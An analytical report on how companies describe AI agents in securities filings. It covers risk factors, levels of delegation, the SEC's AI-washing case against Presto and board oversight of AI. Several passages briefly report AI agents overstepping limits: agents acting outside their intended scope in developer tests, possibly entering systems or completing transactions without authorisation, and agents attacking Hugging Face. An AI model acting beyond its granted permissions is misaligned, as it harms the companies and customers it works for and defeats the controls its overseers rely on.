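None of the sentences mentions an agent or any action that AI might take. They describe AI that produces outputs, and presumably a person decides what to do with them. These warnings would suit software that recommends whether to pay an invoice, but they leave out the main danger of software that sends the money.

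The 2024 reports that the Maastricht researchers quoted don't go much further. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies comes closest to Apple's point about auditing when it admits that there are limits to validating AI tools.

Suppose that an insurer lets an agent settle small claims, a retailer lets one reorder stock, and a manufacturer lets one change its production schedule. All three could use Cooley's sentence about flawed vendor models without changing a word, although the insurer might pay fraudulent claims, the retailer might fill a warehouse with unsaleable coats, and the manufacturer might stop a factory. Cooley itself tells clients to tailor the wording and link the risks to their own business. The insurer could write something like this (invented) passage:

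"AI agents settle claims of up to $2,000 without an employee's approval. A fault in the model we license could cause them to pay many invalid claims before we noticed, and our contract may not allow us to recover the money from the vendor."

This covers all five points in two sentences: the action (settling claims), the agents (the insurer's own, on a licensed model), the status of the event (possible), the safeguard (a $2,000 limit) and the party that bears the loss (the insurer, if the vendor doesn't have to pay).

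The table compares the wording of the three technology companies with Cooley's samples.

| | Apple, 2026 | Alphabet, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 | Cooley's samples for AI users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions named | Entering systems, changing code, sending messages, completing transactions | Acting outside intended scope | Harmful actions at scale; undermining code and research | None; only flawed outputs and failed projects |
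| Whose agents | Apple's and outside developers' | Agents seen in model tests | Its own, and those of any advanced AI developer | The company's AI systems and its vendors' |
| Possible or occurred | Possible | Occurred in tests; severe harm possible | Both | Possible |
| Safeguards | Mainly their limits | Testing | Monitoring, human review and guardrails, which may fall short | None, though Cooley suggests that clients consider describing them |
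| Who bears the loss | Apple, in general terms | Society, among others | Anthropic, through claims that insurance may not cover | The company |

Timing may explain part of the gap between developers and deployers. Apple's financial year ends in late September, so it writes its annual report several months before companies that follow the calendar year. Many of those companies last filed a 10-K in early 2026, before OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. For the early 2026 filings, White & Case's *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors* suggested nine types of AI risk for companies to consider, from system failures to biased content, but did not include AI acting beyond its authority. The annual reports due in early 2027 will better show whether deployers have begun to write about agents.

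Another reason, which may last longer, is that developers test their models and see them fail in many ways, while a retailer may know only that it bought a product that seems to work. But the developer usually doesn't decide how much authority a customer gives an agent. Anthropic can warn that a model might act without permission, but only the retailer can tell investors that it lets the model place orders worth $50,000. Investors would need both pieces of information to judge the risk, and the companies publish them in separate filings, if at all.

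Developers and deployers may also each hope that their contract will shift the loss to the other. Anthropic told investors that its contractual protections might not hold, while Cooley advises companies that use outside AI tools to consider contractual safeguards of their own. If an agent pays a fake $60,000 invoice, the developer's warning to shareholders about customer claims and the deployer's warning about flawed vendor models do not determine who bears the loss.

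### Why lawyers write risk factors broadly

The main reason is that leaving out a warning can harm a company far more than including an unnecessary one, which only makes the report a paragraph longer. If an omitted risk materialises, shareholders may sue, arguing that the company hid it.

Risk factors also help protect a company from liability for forecasts it publishes elsewhere. White & Case calls well-drafted ones "a form of free liability insurance." Suppose a company tells investors that agents will cut the cost of processing invoices by 30% next year, but the agents make so many mistakes that costs rise. If investors sue, a warning about such mistakes in the company's 10-K could help its defense.

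The same incentive helps explain the long lists. "Hide", "withhold" and "conceal" mean much the same thing, but a plaintiff could argue that a company that warned only about false information had not warned about missing information. Lawyers close such gaps by adding verbs. Phrases such as "internal or external systems" also close gaps, since the two adjectives together cover every system.

SEC rules discourage risk factors that could apply to any company, and require companies that include them anyway to put them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". If the whole section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. SEC chair Paul Atkins has complained that cautious companies "dump in the kitchen sink". But companies still have reason to include general risks, because the heading and summary take little work compared with the protection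 they get against a lawsuit.

The law firm White & Case warns companies not to say that a risk "may" materialise if it already has, because shareholders have sued over such wording. The SEC has also brought cases over it, although it has signalled that it may bring fewer. The legal risk could be one reason why Alphabet and Anthropic reported what their models had done in tests. A company can also address the problem with a general caution like the one Apple used in 2025, which requires it to disclose much less.

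Describing safeguards carries a different risk, because someone can check whether the description is true. A company might write, for example, that an employee approves every payment above $10,000. White & Case's advice on climate risks tells companies to avoid "aspirational commitments" that their internal governance doesn't support, and a careful lawyer would probably say the same about AI agents. Cooley suggests that companies consider explaining how they manage AI risks. A company can follow both pieces of advice if its controls exist, but one that isn't sure whether its controls work has a good reason to leave them out.

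### The case that the warnings are mostly self-protection

Given these incentives, a sceptic would expect companies to warn about agents even if they had learned nothing about their own. The timing fits that view. Herrera links the new warnings to a series of widely reported incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. Apple's lawyers could have written most of the company's warning from news reports alone.

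The warnings also don't help investors compare risks. Apple did not estimate how likely an agent is to exceed its permissions, or how much that might cost. Anthropic's investors have to find the passages about agents among 93 pages that also cover staff retention, data centres and the supply of computing power.

Anthropic also has commercial reasons to sound worried. Ortutay observes that the company courts business customers by emphasising safety, so a frightening risk section may do its reputation little harm. But Anthropic's lawyers evidently think this candour is risky. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that the company warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

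Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, who runs a register of AI harms, also argues that the prospectus treats harm to other people only as a risk to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about the risks to everyone else. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and does not mention the loss of human skills.

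This is partly a complaint about the law, since a prospectus is meant to inform people who might buy the shares. But one of his proposals would help investors too. He wants companies to report who checks the AI and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. An investor who knew that about an invoice agent could make a reasonable guess at how many bad payments would get through.

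### The case that new, specific wording carries information

The strongest reason to take the warnings seriously is that companies are legally liable for them. The website The State of AI argues that for years Anthropic could talk about existential risk with few consequences, and that doing so even helped set it apart from competitors. In a prospectus, the company is legally accountable for what it tells people deciding whether to buy its shares. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research whom Ortutay interviewed, also praised the transparency that US exchanges require.

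Legal liability makes some statements in company filings more credible than others. The law punishes companies for false statements and misleading omissions, but a company that warns about a disaster that never happens has little to fear. Liability therefore gives investors little reason to believe that a catastrophe is likely just because Anthropic mentioned one, but much more reason to believe that four models entered other organisations' systems, because a false statement about that could be expensive.

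Changes in wording can also be informative. White & Case reminds companies to keep their risk factors current to the day they file, not just to the end of the financial year. Apple's warning should therefore reflect what the company considered important in early November 2026. The warning also means that, from 3 November, Apple can hardly claim it had not foreseen an agent completing a transaction without authorisation, however the courts treat that.

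Investors learn much less from a new warning once many companies have copied it. One way to test how much a warning reveals about a company is to imagine it in another company's report. Microsoft could use Apple's list of verbs by changing only the company name. Most retailers could not use Alphabet's sentence, because they don't test AI models before release. Very few companies could truthfully write that AI increasingly performs their research on AI safety.

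By that test, Apple's warning contains a good deal of information about AI agents but little about Apple. It would probably also miss the top grade in the UK study, because it describes what could go wrong but not what Apple does about it. It is still an improvement on 2025, because investors can learn from it which powers to ask about: access to systems, code, messages and transactions.

Companies can describe a risk more precisely when they have measured it. According to Herrera, Anthropic estimated in its prospectus that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. A similar disclosure about agents might include the share of tasks in which an agent tried to exceed its permissions and how often the company's controls stopped it.

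## What work do companies say agents do, and what limits do they promise?

Apple's warning suggests which powers investors could ask about, but companies that disclose those powers usually do so in the business section or management's discussion rather than the risk factors. Several companies have given their most precise figures in shareholder letters, results releases and earnings calls instead.

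### Customer service and sales

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, both develops and deploys AI agents. Other companies build agents with its Agentforce product, and Salesforce uses Agentforce to answer its own customers' questions. The business section of its 10-K for the year to January 2026, part of the *FY26 Annual Report* (2026), describes at length what customers' agents can do, such as update a sales forecast or launch a marketing campaign.

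Salesforce describes its own customer support much more briefly. It says that Agentforce "can resolve customer issues swiftly and accurately" and takes over simple, repetitive tasks from support engineers. The business section doesn't state the number of issues resolved, the error rate, or whether the agent may do more than answer, such as give a customer a refund.

The chief executive's letter to shareholders contains more figures, but they are about Salesforce's customers. The letter appears in the same document as the 10-K but isn't part of it, so the officers' certifications don't cover the letter. According to the letter, an agent at Southwest Airlines "autonomously resolves" 20% of the airline's 20 million annual customer requests, or about four million. If the agent only answers questions about luggage limits, Southwest has delegated very little. If it rebooks flights and issues refunds,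 it is at level 3 or 4 on the scale of delegation (acting within limits, or with review only afterwards), and a 1% error rate would affect 40,000 requests a year.

Siemens uses agents to qualify 500 sales leads a day, which means judging which potential customers are worth a salesperson's time. A person still makes the sale, so this looks like level 1, where the agent only suggests. But if nobody reviews the leads the agent rejects, those rejections are final and the agent is closer to level 4. Salesforce puts the saving at 1,200 hours a year per "human agent", which would be 60% of a 2,000-hour working year, but doesn't explain in the letter how the saving was measured.

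The letter also mentions Lennar, a home builder whose agents have "autonomously" scheduled thousands of home tours. These agents do make commitments for the company, though a mistaken booking is easy to undo. An agent at SharkNinja, which makes household appliances, has taken part in 250,000 "consumer engagements", a phrase that could cover anything from a greeting to a sale.

In a results release, Salesforce introduced its own measure, the "Agentic Work Unit", to count tasks accomplished by an AI agent. It reported 2.4 billion units to date across Agentforce and its messaging product, Slack. The total shows that customers use the agents heavily, but it doesn't measure how much authority customers give the agents.

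Salesforce was clearer about approval for a newer set of sales agents. According to its *FY27 Q1 Highlights*, these agents find leads, book meetings and generate price quotes, while salespeople keep "full visibility and final approval". That would put the quotes at level 2, where the agent acts only after a person approves. It is less clear whether a salesperson also approves each meeting.

### Software and finance

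Coding is one of the main uses of AI models. Borri and colleagues report that it accounted for 33.2% of tokens in a sample of OpenRouter requests from June to October 2026. Agent tasks, such as running workflows, accounted for another 33.3%. Coding's share of requests is probably smaller than its share of tokens, because the average coding request uses 61,007 tokens, compared with 9,477 for requests outside these two categories.

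Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code. Claude now writes 90% of its own code, according to *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a report on the filing by the French technology news site LeMagIT. But this percentage doesn't show who decides whether to use the code. Anthropic is at level 2 if an engineer reads and approves every change, even if Claude writes all of the code, and at level 4 if engineers only check a sample afterwards.

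Anthropic may also intend to delegate much more. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI do the research that produces better AI. He reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If he is right, a description of how Anthropic's engineers supervise its models today may soon be out of date.

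Banks and insurers use AI in financial decisions. Bundschuh and Fassbach, an insurance broker and a lawyer who specialises in directors' liability, reviewed the 2025 10-Ks of 26 large companies. They report that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Bank of America discussed AI in credit scoring, fraud detection and algorithmic trading. AIG and Berkshire Hathaway discussed the risks of using AI in underwriting (deciding whom to insure and at what price).

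Bundschuh and Fassbach don't quote the filings, and the name of a function isn't enough to place it on the scale. A fraud detection system that alerts an employee is at level 1, while one that blocks a customer's card by itself is at level 3 or 4. Some of these systems may not be agents, because software that scores a loan application in a single step doesn't carry out a series of actions. The same problem would arise with claims, purchasing and accounting. For example, "We use AI in claims processing" could describe software that sorts incoming letters or software that pays the claims.

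### Savings and staff numbers

Some companies report how AI has affected their costs but don't describe the work in detail. In its results release for the last quarter of 2025, the payments company and bank Klarna credited "AI-enabled productivity" with transforming its cost structure. Since the end of 2022, its revenue had grown by 104%, while its headcount had fallen by 49% and its operating expenses by 8%.

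Much of Klarna's AI work is in customer service. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that Klarna's AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of all chats. By early 2026, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time human agents. But its chief executive had said in mid-2025 that Klarna would use people for "VIP" service.

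Klarna employs far fewer people than it did, but the figures don't separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as hiring freezes or outsourcing. The directors of the group's Swedish holding company gave a different picture of costs in Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*. They reported that operating expenses before credit losses rose by 4% in 2025, and attributed this mainly to share-based pay and currency movements, without mentioning AI. This doesn't contradict the release, which covers a different part of the group and a different period, but an investor who read only the release would have seen the more flattering comparison.

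Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com, made a similar claim on an earnings call in February 2026. According to PYMNTS's *AI Cuts Booking Holdings Customer Service Costs 10% as Volumes Rise*, its finance chief credited generative AI with lowering customer service costs by 10% while the company handled 10% more bookings. If both figures are exact, the customer service cost per booking fell by about 18%. These results are useful for judging the software's value, but they give almost no information about what it may do without approval.

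Bundschuh and Fassbach note that IBM, Salesforce and Pinterest disclosed AI-related job cuts, and that some companies face accusations of falsely blaming AI for layoffs. Some market-wide evidence suggests that agents reduce hiring. Borri and colleagues found that companies one standard deviation more exposed to agents had 2.11% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months. In a separate test around the release of a coding agent, the slowdown was concentrated in non-senior jobs. But they inferred exposure from share prices, so they can't confirm that agents caused a particular company's job cuts.

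The table places the main examples on the scale of delegation.

| Company | Work | Reported figure | Where the company or its supplier reported it | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Airlines | Resolving customer requests | About 4 million a year | Salesforce's shareholder letter | 3 or 4 if the agent can change bookings; otherwise barely delegation |
| Siemens | Qualifying sales leads | 500 a day | Salesforce's shareholder letter | 1 for leads passed on; possibly 4 for leads rejected |
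| Lennar | Scheduling home tours | "Thousands" | Salesforce's shareholder letter | 3 or 4 |
| Salesforce | Answering support questions | None in the business section | 10-K | Unclear |
| Klarna | Customer service chats | Work of more than 850 full-time staff | Company disclosure cited by Sacra | Unclear |
| Booking Holdings | Customer service | Costs down 10% | Earnings call | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Writing code | 90% of Claude's code | Registration statement, according to LeMagIT | 2 if a person approves every change |

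### Presto: when people did the work

A precise figure can still mislead if the company defines it in an unusual way. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto, a restaurant technology company, told investors that its voice system took over 95% of drive-thru orders without intervention, but people were entering most or all of the orders taken with Presto's own software. Presto agreed to the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

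In November 2021 Presto agreed to go public by merging with Ventoux, a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC). A SPAC is a listed shell company that raises money to merge with a private business. The merger closed in September 2022, along with a private share sale that raised about $55.5 million.

Until that month, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on technology that another company, Hi Auto, owned and operated. Presto mentioned Hi Auto in some documents, but the SEC found that Presto hadn't made clear how much it relied on the supplier. Several filings connected with the merger described the system as "our technology".

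Presto then began to install units with its own software. In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, it claimed that Presto Voice "eliminat[es] human order taking". In fact, the first version of the new software worked like this:

1. The customer spoke, and the software turned the speech into text.
2. The text appeared in front of a worker at an off-site location, for example in the Philippines or India.
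3. The worker entered the order into the restaurant's ordering system.
4. The software turned the confirmation into speech for the customer.

A person therefore entered every order. This was below level 1, because the software only supplied a transcript and the worker decided what to enter. In June 2023 Presto began testing a more advanced version that could complete some orders alone, but people still had to enter about 70% of orders.

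Presto reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, and used that term interchangeably with "automated order completion". The figure was misleading because Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If a worker in the Philippines typed in the whole order and nobody at the restaurant had to help, Presto counted the order as free of intervention. For the units that ran on Hi Auto's technology, the rates came from Hi Auto, and Presto had not independently verified them.

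In October 2022 a Presto executive told colleagues to avoid the term "automation rate" with customers because it implied "no supervision which isn't true". In January 2023 another executive objected that Presto was advertising 95% accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". In August 2023, according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*, the company was still claiming that Presto Voice took more than 95% of orders "without any human intervention".

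Presto corrected its statements only after learning that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it disclosed that off-site workers entered and corrected orders. In November it added that more than 70% of orders needed their help. In December it clarified that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the advanced version. At most of the locations using its own software, people were involved in every order. Even when Presto left out off-site workers, its average non-intervention rate was 85%.

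An analyst who covered Presto's shares learned only from the November disclosure that people took most of the orders, and the SEC treated this as evidence that the information was material. The SEC also found that Presto had no established process for drafting, reviewing or approving its periodic reports, and that nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy. Some of the misleading figures appeared in presentations that Presto had furnished rather than filed, but the SEC still included them in its case.

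On 14 January 2025 the SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the securities laws but did not fine it, citing the company's poor finances and cooperation. According to Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025), this was the agency's first "AI-washing" (overstating what a company's AI does) case against a company that had gone public through a SPAC. The order named no executives as respondents and awarded investors no compensation.

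Nasdaq suspended trading in Presto Automation's shares in August 2024. Mira (2025), in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*, reports that an investor group bought the company's assets that December and put $18 million into the business, which continued under private ownership with the same team and product.

Presto claimed to have delegated more work than it had. A company that wanted to seem cautious could instead claim that employees approve its agent's payments when they don't. Investigators could test both kinds of claim against staffing records, system logs and internal messages, but investors rarely have access to them.

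### What companies promise about control

If an invoice agent paid a fraudster, an investigator would want to know whether the company had promised to have a person approve payments, to limit the agent's permissions or spending, or to test it before use. The investigator would also look for promises to keep logs, to let employees stop the agent, and to report incidents.

The business section of Salesforce's filing covers permissions, logs and the ability to intervene. Salesforce also offers customers tools for testing agents, but it doesn't promise that anyone will use them. The section includes no promise to require human approval of particular actions, cap what agents can spend, or report incidents that agents cause.

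The exact wording matters as much as the subject. These phrases all come from the business section, with the qualifying words in bold:

- AI agents "**aim to** increase productivity". This remains true if productivity falls.
- Data 360, the system that supplies agents with information, "is **designed to** make every data point permissioned". This describes the intention, even if the system fails.
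- A built-in "Trust Layer" is there to "**help** customers safely use their data". Any amount of help would be enough.
- Organisations can "intervene **when needed**". It isn't clear who decides when that is.

Other qualifiers can remove a promise altogether. Suppose a company writes, "We seek to have employees approve agents' payments where appropriate." The company could let an agent pay every invoice without approval and not contradict that sentence, because it might never have considered approval appropriate. "Employees may review payments" is no better, since it allows review without requiring it.

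Apple warned that agents could exceed their permissions, so a company that says its controls are "designed to" prevent this may be more honest than one that guarantees they will.

### One passage, clause by clause

Salesforce makes a stronger statement about Agentforce: "Every agent operates within defined permissions with full observability, governance, and auditability." The next sentence lists what organisations can do with this information. The table shows how much of the passage someone could check.

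| Clause | What someone could check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Every agent operates within defined permissions" | Whether an agent can open a record or take an action that its settings forbid | How broad the permissions are |
| "with full observability, governance, and auditability" | Whether the logs record every action | Whether anyone reads the logs, and what "governance" involves |
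| Organisations can "see what agents are doing, measure their performance" | Whether the product provides these tools | Whether the agents perform well |
| They can "understand why decisions were made" | Whether the product gives a reason for each decision | Whether that reason is the real one |
| They can "intervene when needed" | Whether a person can stop an agent, and how quickly | Whether this happens before or after the harm |

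The first clause counts as a commitment here because one counterexample would disprove it. "Every" allows no exceptions, and Salesforce left out the "designed to" that it used for Data 360. A customer could test the claim by giving an agent access to one client's orders and then trying to make it retrieve another client's, but an investor without an Agentforce subscription could not.

Even if the clause is true, it may offer little protection, because Salesforce promises that the software enforces the limits its customers choose, not that those limits are sensible. An invoice agent with permission to pay any amount to anyone would still be operating "within defined permissions".

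The claim about understanding decisions is the hardest to check, because a product can display a plausible explanation for a refund without showing what caused the model to approve it.

"Auditability" means that someone could examine the agent's actions later, which would be useful in a lawsuit, but not that an employee or outside auditor regularly does so. The ability to intervene, like "human oversight", is consistent with every level of the scale.

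Elsewhere in the 10-K, Salesforce lists "commitments", along with "goals" and "targets", among the words that identify forward-looking statements. US law gives such statements some protection against lawsuits, so a promise that a company calls a commitment may be legally weaker than a statement about what its agents do now.

### How filings compare with company AI policies

Companies often publish their AI principles outside their filings. In its *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report*, Salesforce says its "Responsible Agentic AI Principles" are meant to keep people at the centre of the technology. It also says it has "implemented new AI agent guardrails" to help protect customer data and make AI safe and reliable.

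The 10-K's business section repeats the idea of "humans at the center" but doesn't mention the principles by name. On ethics, it says only that Salesforce aspires "to create a framework for the ethical and humane use of technology". This is weaker than the impact report, which describes principles and guardrails that already exist. The 10-K is firmer on technical controls. It states without qualification that every agent operates within its permissions, while the impact report says guardrails "help protect" data. One likely reason is that permissions and logs are product features that Salesforce wants to sell.

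In its 10-K, Salesforce links to its impact report for workforce information but states that the contents of the websites it mentions "are not incorporated" in the filing. The principles therefore aren't part of the 10-K, although a false statement on a website can still mislead investors. The claim that salespeople have "final approval" over agents' work also appears outside the 10-K. Salesforce published that claim after the financial year ended, so the next annual report will be a better test of whether the company is willing to repeat it in a filing.

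Anthropic refers to its "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The phrase is too general to test, unlike the details of voting rights that follow it. Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to bear costs for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal company. This is one reader's judgement, and he is unusually worried about AI, but it suggests that a company known for discussing AI risk may still soften its position for investors.

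Klarna's annual report lists internal policies on subjects such as money laundering, credit, data privacy and pay. None of them is specifically about AI, although Klarna describes its business as "AI-powered". The list gives only examples, so Klarna may well have an AI policy, or it may cover AI in its general risk policy. But bondholders can't tell from the list whether anyone has set limits on what Klarna's AI may do.

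## Who on the board is responsible for AI agents?

Executives decide what an AI agent may do, and the board of directors is supposed to check how they decide. Shareholders can look in the proxy statement and the board's committee charters to see which directors are responsible for this. Most US companies disclose nothing about board oversight of AI. Even when a large company's charter covers AI, it may not distinguish an agent that can spend money from a chatbot.

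### How many boards disclose that they oversee AI

The widest count comes from *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) by ISS, a proxy adviser, which is a firm that advises investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings. As of January 2026, 245 of the 3,048 US companies ISS reviewed (8%) disclosed board-level oversight of AI, and 275 (9%) disclosed an AI policy. Nearly 75% of the companies that disclosed oversight were in five sectors, including industrials and information technology.

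Other studies found much higher shares. *Artificial Intelligence and Governance* (2026), by ISS-Corporate, a sister business that advises companies, covers the S&P 500 and the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 US companies. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, by Wenger of Glass Lewis, the other large proxy adviser, covers the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100. *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures*, by the accounting firm EY, covers the 80 Fortune 100 companies that had filed their proxy statements and 10-Ks by the end of July 2025.

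| Source | Companies | What counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 3,048 in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500 | Board-level oversight of AI | January 2026 | 8% |
| ISS-Corporate | Russell 3000 | Board oversight of AI | 2025 | 6% |
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500 | Board oversight of AI | 2025 | 22% |
| EY | 80 of the Fortune 100 | A committee charged with overseeing AI | To July 2025 | 40% |
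| EY | 80 of the Fortune 100 | AI in the proxy statement's section on risk oversight | To July 2025 | 48% |
| Wenger | S&P 100 | Oversight by the full board or a committee | 2025 | 54% |

Company size explains most of the spread. In ISS-Corporate's data, 22% of the S&P 500 (about 110 companies) and 6% of the Russell 3000 (about 180) disclosed any oversight. Nearly all S&P 500 companies are also in the Russell 3000, so only about 70 of the 2,500 smaller companies (3%) did. If 54 of the 110 belong to the S&P 100, as Wenger's figure implies, the share among the next 400 companies is about 14%. This estimate is rough because the two firms may have used different definitions.

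Wenger's figures come from proxy statements, while EY read both proxy statements and 10-Ks. Both counts could therefore miss a company that assigns AI to a committee in the committee's charter, since charters are usually posted only on company websites.

The studies also count different things. EY's two figures are for the same 80 companies, and EY notes that some of the 48% list AI only as one of many risks. Wenger's 54% includes companies where the full board oversees AI. Of the companies that disclosed oversight, 63% assigned it to a committee. That is about 34% of the S&P 100, close to EY's 40%.

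ISS concludes that most companies are adopting AI in a "policy vacuum", but its data don't fully support this because they cover only what companies disclose. In Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026), 41% of 200 executives involved in AI governance reported a complete inventory of the AI models in use, with a named owner for each. These executives work at larger companies around the world and were describing their own work, so the figure may overstate how common such inventories are. Still, many companies probably have internal rules that they don't publish.

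Companies tell investors little about how often management reports to the board. In EY's sample, only 9% of companies gave any indication of this for AI, compared with 99% for cybersecurity, where SEC rules have required disclosure about board oversight since 2023. Even for cybersecurity, only 60% committed to an interval such as quarterly or annually, and the rest used words like "regularly". If an agent pays invoices all month and an employee checks only a sample afterwards, a board that asks about the agent once a year could learn of a problem eleven months late.

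### Which committee gets the job

Boards give responsibility for AI to the audit committee more often than to any other single committee. In EY's sample, 21% of companies chose the audit committee and 25% chose other committees, such as technology or governance, with a few using both. EY found that these other committees tended to describe their AI work in more detail and were more likely to have it in their charters. An audit committee may simply add AI to a long list of duties.

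EY's *Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026) reports that 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, up from 10% in 2018, but that most companies have added technology to an existing committee's work instead.

Lockheed Martin, the defence company, divides oversight of AI among board committees according to how the company uses it. Wenger reports that the full board keeps primary oversight. The audit committee discusses "the use of AI in finance, accounting and auditing applications", a second committee covers classified programmes, and a third oversees a plan that includes ethics training for AI developers. An agent that pays Lockheed's suppliers would clearly fall under the audit committee. At Citigroup, the technology committee oversees the bank's approach to generative AI, and it is less obvious whether that committee or the audit committee would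 oversee a payment agent.

Alphabet has a similar problem. In October 2025 it set up a Risk and Compliance Committee, which Alphabet (2026) told shareholders would give regulatory and operational risks more specialised attention. The new committee isn't responsible for risks that another committee directly oversees. *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight*, a Bloomberg Law commentary, argues that the board therefore needs to define how the committees' mandates fit together. If an agent exceeded its permissions and leaked customers' data, directors could reasonably disagree about whether this was a data security problem or an operational one.

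### How many directors know about AI

EY found that 37% of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for at least one director in 2026. The Conference Board, which counted individual directors rather than companies, found that 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had AI expertise in 2025.

If every S&P 500 board had 11 members, there would be 5,500 seats. EY also reports that 5% of directors had AI experience, which would be about 275 directors, or one or two per board when spread over 185 companies (37%). The Conference Board's 2.7% would be about 150 directors, who could sit on the boards of at most 30% of companies. The remaining gap, between 2.7% and 5% of directors, may come from timing, since EY's data run seven months later, and from a looser test, since a director can have some experience of AI without being an expert.

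The Conference Board muddies this by describing its figure for technology skills, 51%, as a share of directors in one place and of companies in another. It only makes sense as a share of directors. According to Morgan Stanley, 96% of S&P 500 companies have at least three non-executive directors with technology skills. (Non-executive directors sit on the board but don't help run the company.)

Morgan Stanley's figure for AI is far higher than either. Using ISS data from June 2026, it found that 68% of S&P 500 companies had a non-executive director with AI skills, and that about a fifth of all non-executive directors had them. EY's 5% is from almost the same date, so the roughly fourfold gap seems to come from the definition alone. EY counts experience that the company cites in its proxy statement, whereas ISS decides for itself which directors have AI skills.

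Much of the growth in directors' reported AI experience may come from rewritten biographies. EY found in 2025 that most companies that had added AI experience to directors' biographies did so for sitting directors. The experience ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics. In Morgan Stanley's data, 62% of the directors with AI skills joined their boards in 2022 or earlier, almost the same share as among all directors. Some may have learned a lot since joining, but boards haven't acquired these skills mainly by recruiting specialists.

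Boards don't seem eager to add AI specialists. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 27% of about 600 US directors rated specialist expertise, in AI or another field, as very important in their next board candidate, while 81% said this about fitting the board's culture. MSCI's *Enhancing AI Governance* notes that investors also see trade-offs in giving a seat to a specialist, and suggests alternatives such as educating the whole board or having an independent expert report to it regularly.

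Having a director with AI skills doesn't guarantee that a company has written rules for AI. In ISS's data, 481 companies had such a director, but only 275 disclosed an AI policy. For overseeing an invoice agent, technical knowledge may matter less than knowing what to ask, such as how many payments the agent made last quarter without anyone's approval. But directors can ask only if someone puts the agent on the agenda, which depends partly on the charter.

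### What the charters contain

The table covers audit, risk and technology committees, and a Microsoft committee that deals with public policy. The wording comes from Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025), Meta's *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025), Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee*, FedEx's *Cyber and technology oversight committee charter*, Citigroup's *Technology Committee Charter* and the *Charter of the Audit & Risk Management Committee* (2025) of Deckers, a footwear company. Microsoft quotes its committee's charter in *Reporting governance and approach*.

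| Committee | Main verbs | AI | Related duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Audit & Privacy | "Oversee" | Generative AI, as part of product compliance | Quarterly briefings, but on privacy |
| Meta, Risk & Strategy | "Review and assess" | Not mentioned | Reviews technology initiatives |
| Alphabet, Risk and Compliance | "Review and discuss" | Not mentioned | Gets management reports "as necessary or appropriate" |
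| FedEx, Cyber and Technology Oversight | "Review and discuss" | AI in operations and services; AI risks | Reviews the plan for responding to cyber incidents |
| Citigroup, Technology | "Oversee and review" | Information from management about generative AI policies | Reviews "delegated governance" for AI |
| Deckers, Audit & Risk Management | "Assess and monitor" | Not mentioned under technology risk | Promptly discusses material cyber incidents |
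| Microsoft, Environmental, Social, and Public Policy | Assist the board in "overseeing" | Policies and risks concerning "responsible artificial intelligence" | Also covers privacy and digital safety |

The Meta, Alphabet and FedEx charters, Citigroup's clauses on AI, and Deckers' clauses on technology risk contain nothing about AI agents, autonomy, or limits on what software may do without approval. None of them requires management to report incidents caused by AI or sets a schedule for reports on AI. Citigroup's phrase "delegated governance" more likely refers to who within the bank governs a new technology than to what the technology may do.

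The verbs describing committees' duties often require little. A committee can "review" a policy by reading a slide about it, and "discuss" it by also having a conversation. "Oversee" is broader and suggests continuing attention, but it doesn't require any particular act. Boards use a stronger verb, "approve", when they want control. Deckers' committee must approve the annual plan for internal audits, and Meta's must approve or reject management's choice of the employee who runs its privacy programme. A similar clause for agents, invented here as an example, might read: "The committee shall approve any increase in the amount an AI agent may pay without an employee's approval." An auditor could check compliance against the minutes and the payment system's settings.

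FedEx's clause on AI in operations is the most relevant to deployers. Its committee must "periodically" discuss how the company uses or might use AI in its operations, services and strategies, which would include agents that reroute parcels or answer customers. The charter sets no minimum frequency for these discussions, though it requires the committee to review the charter itself every year.

A charter that doesn't mention AI can still cover agents. Meta's audit committee periodically reviews the company's internal controls over financial reporting, and Deckers' oversees how management designs and maintains them. An invoice agent that kept paying fake invoices at either company could reveal a weakness in those controls. Alphabet's charter covers "operational risks", which surely include an agent deleting a customer's files. Alphabet's committee also reviews the company's risk disclosures,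 so its members should have read the warning that agents had acted outside their intended scope in tests.

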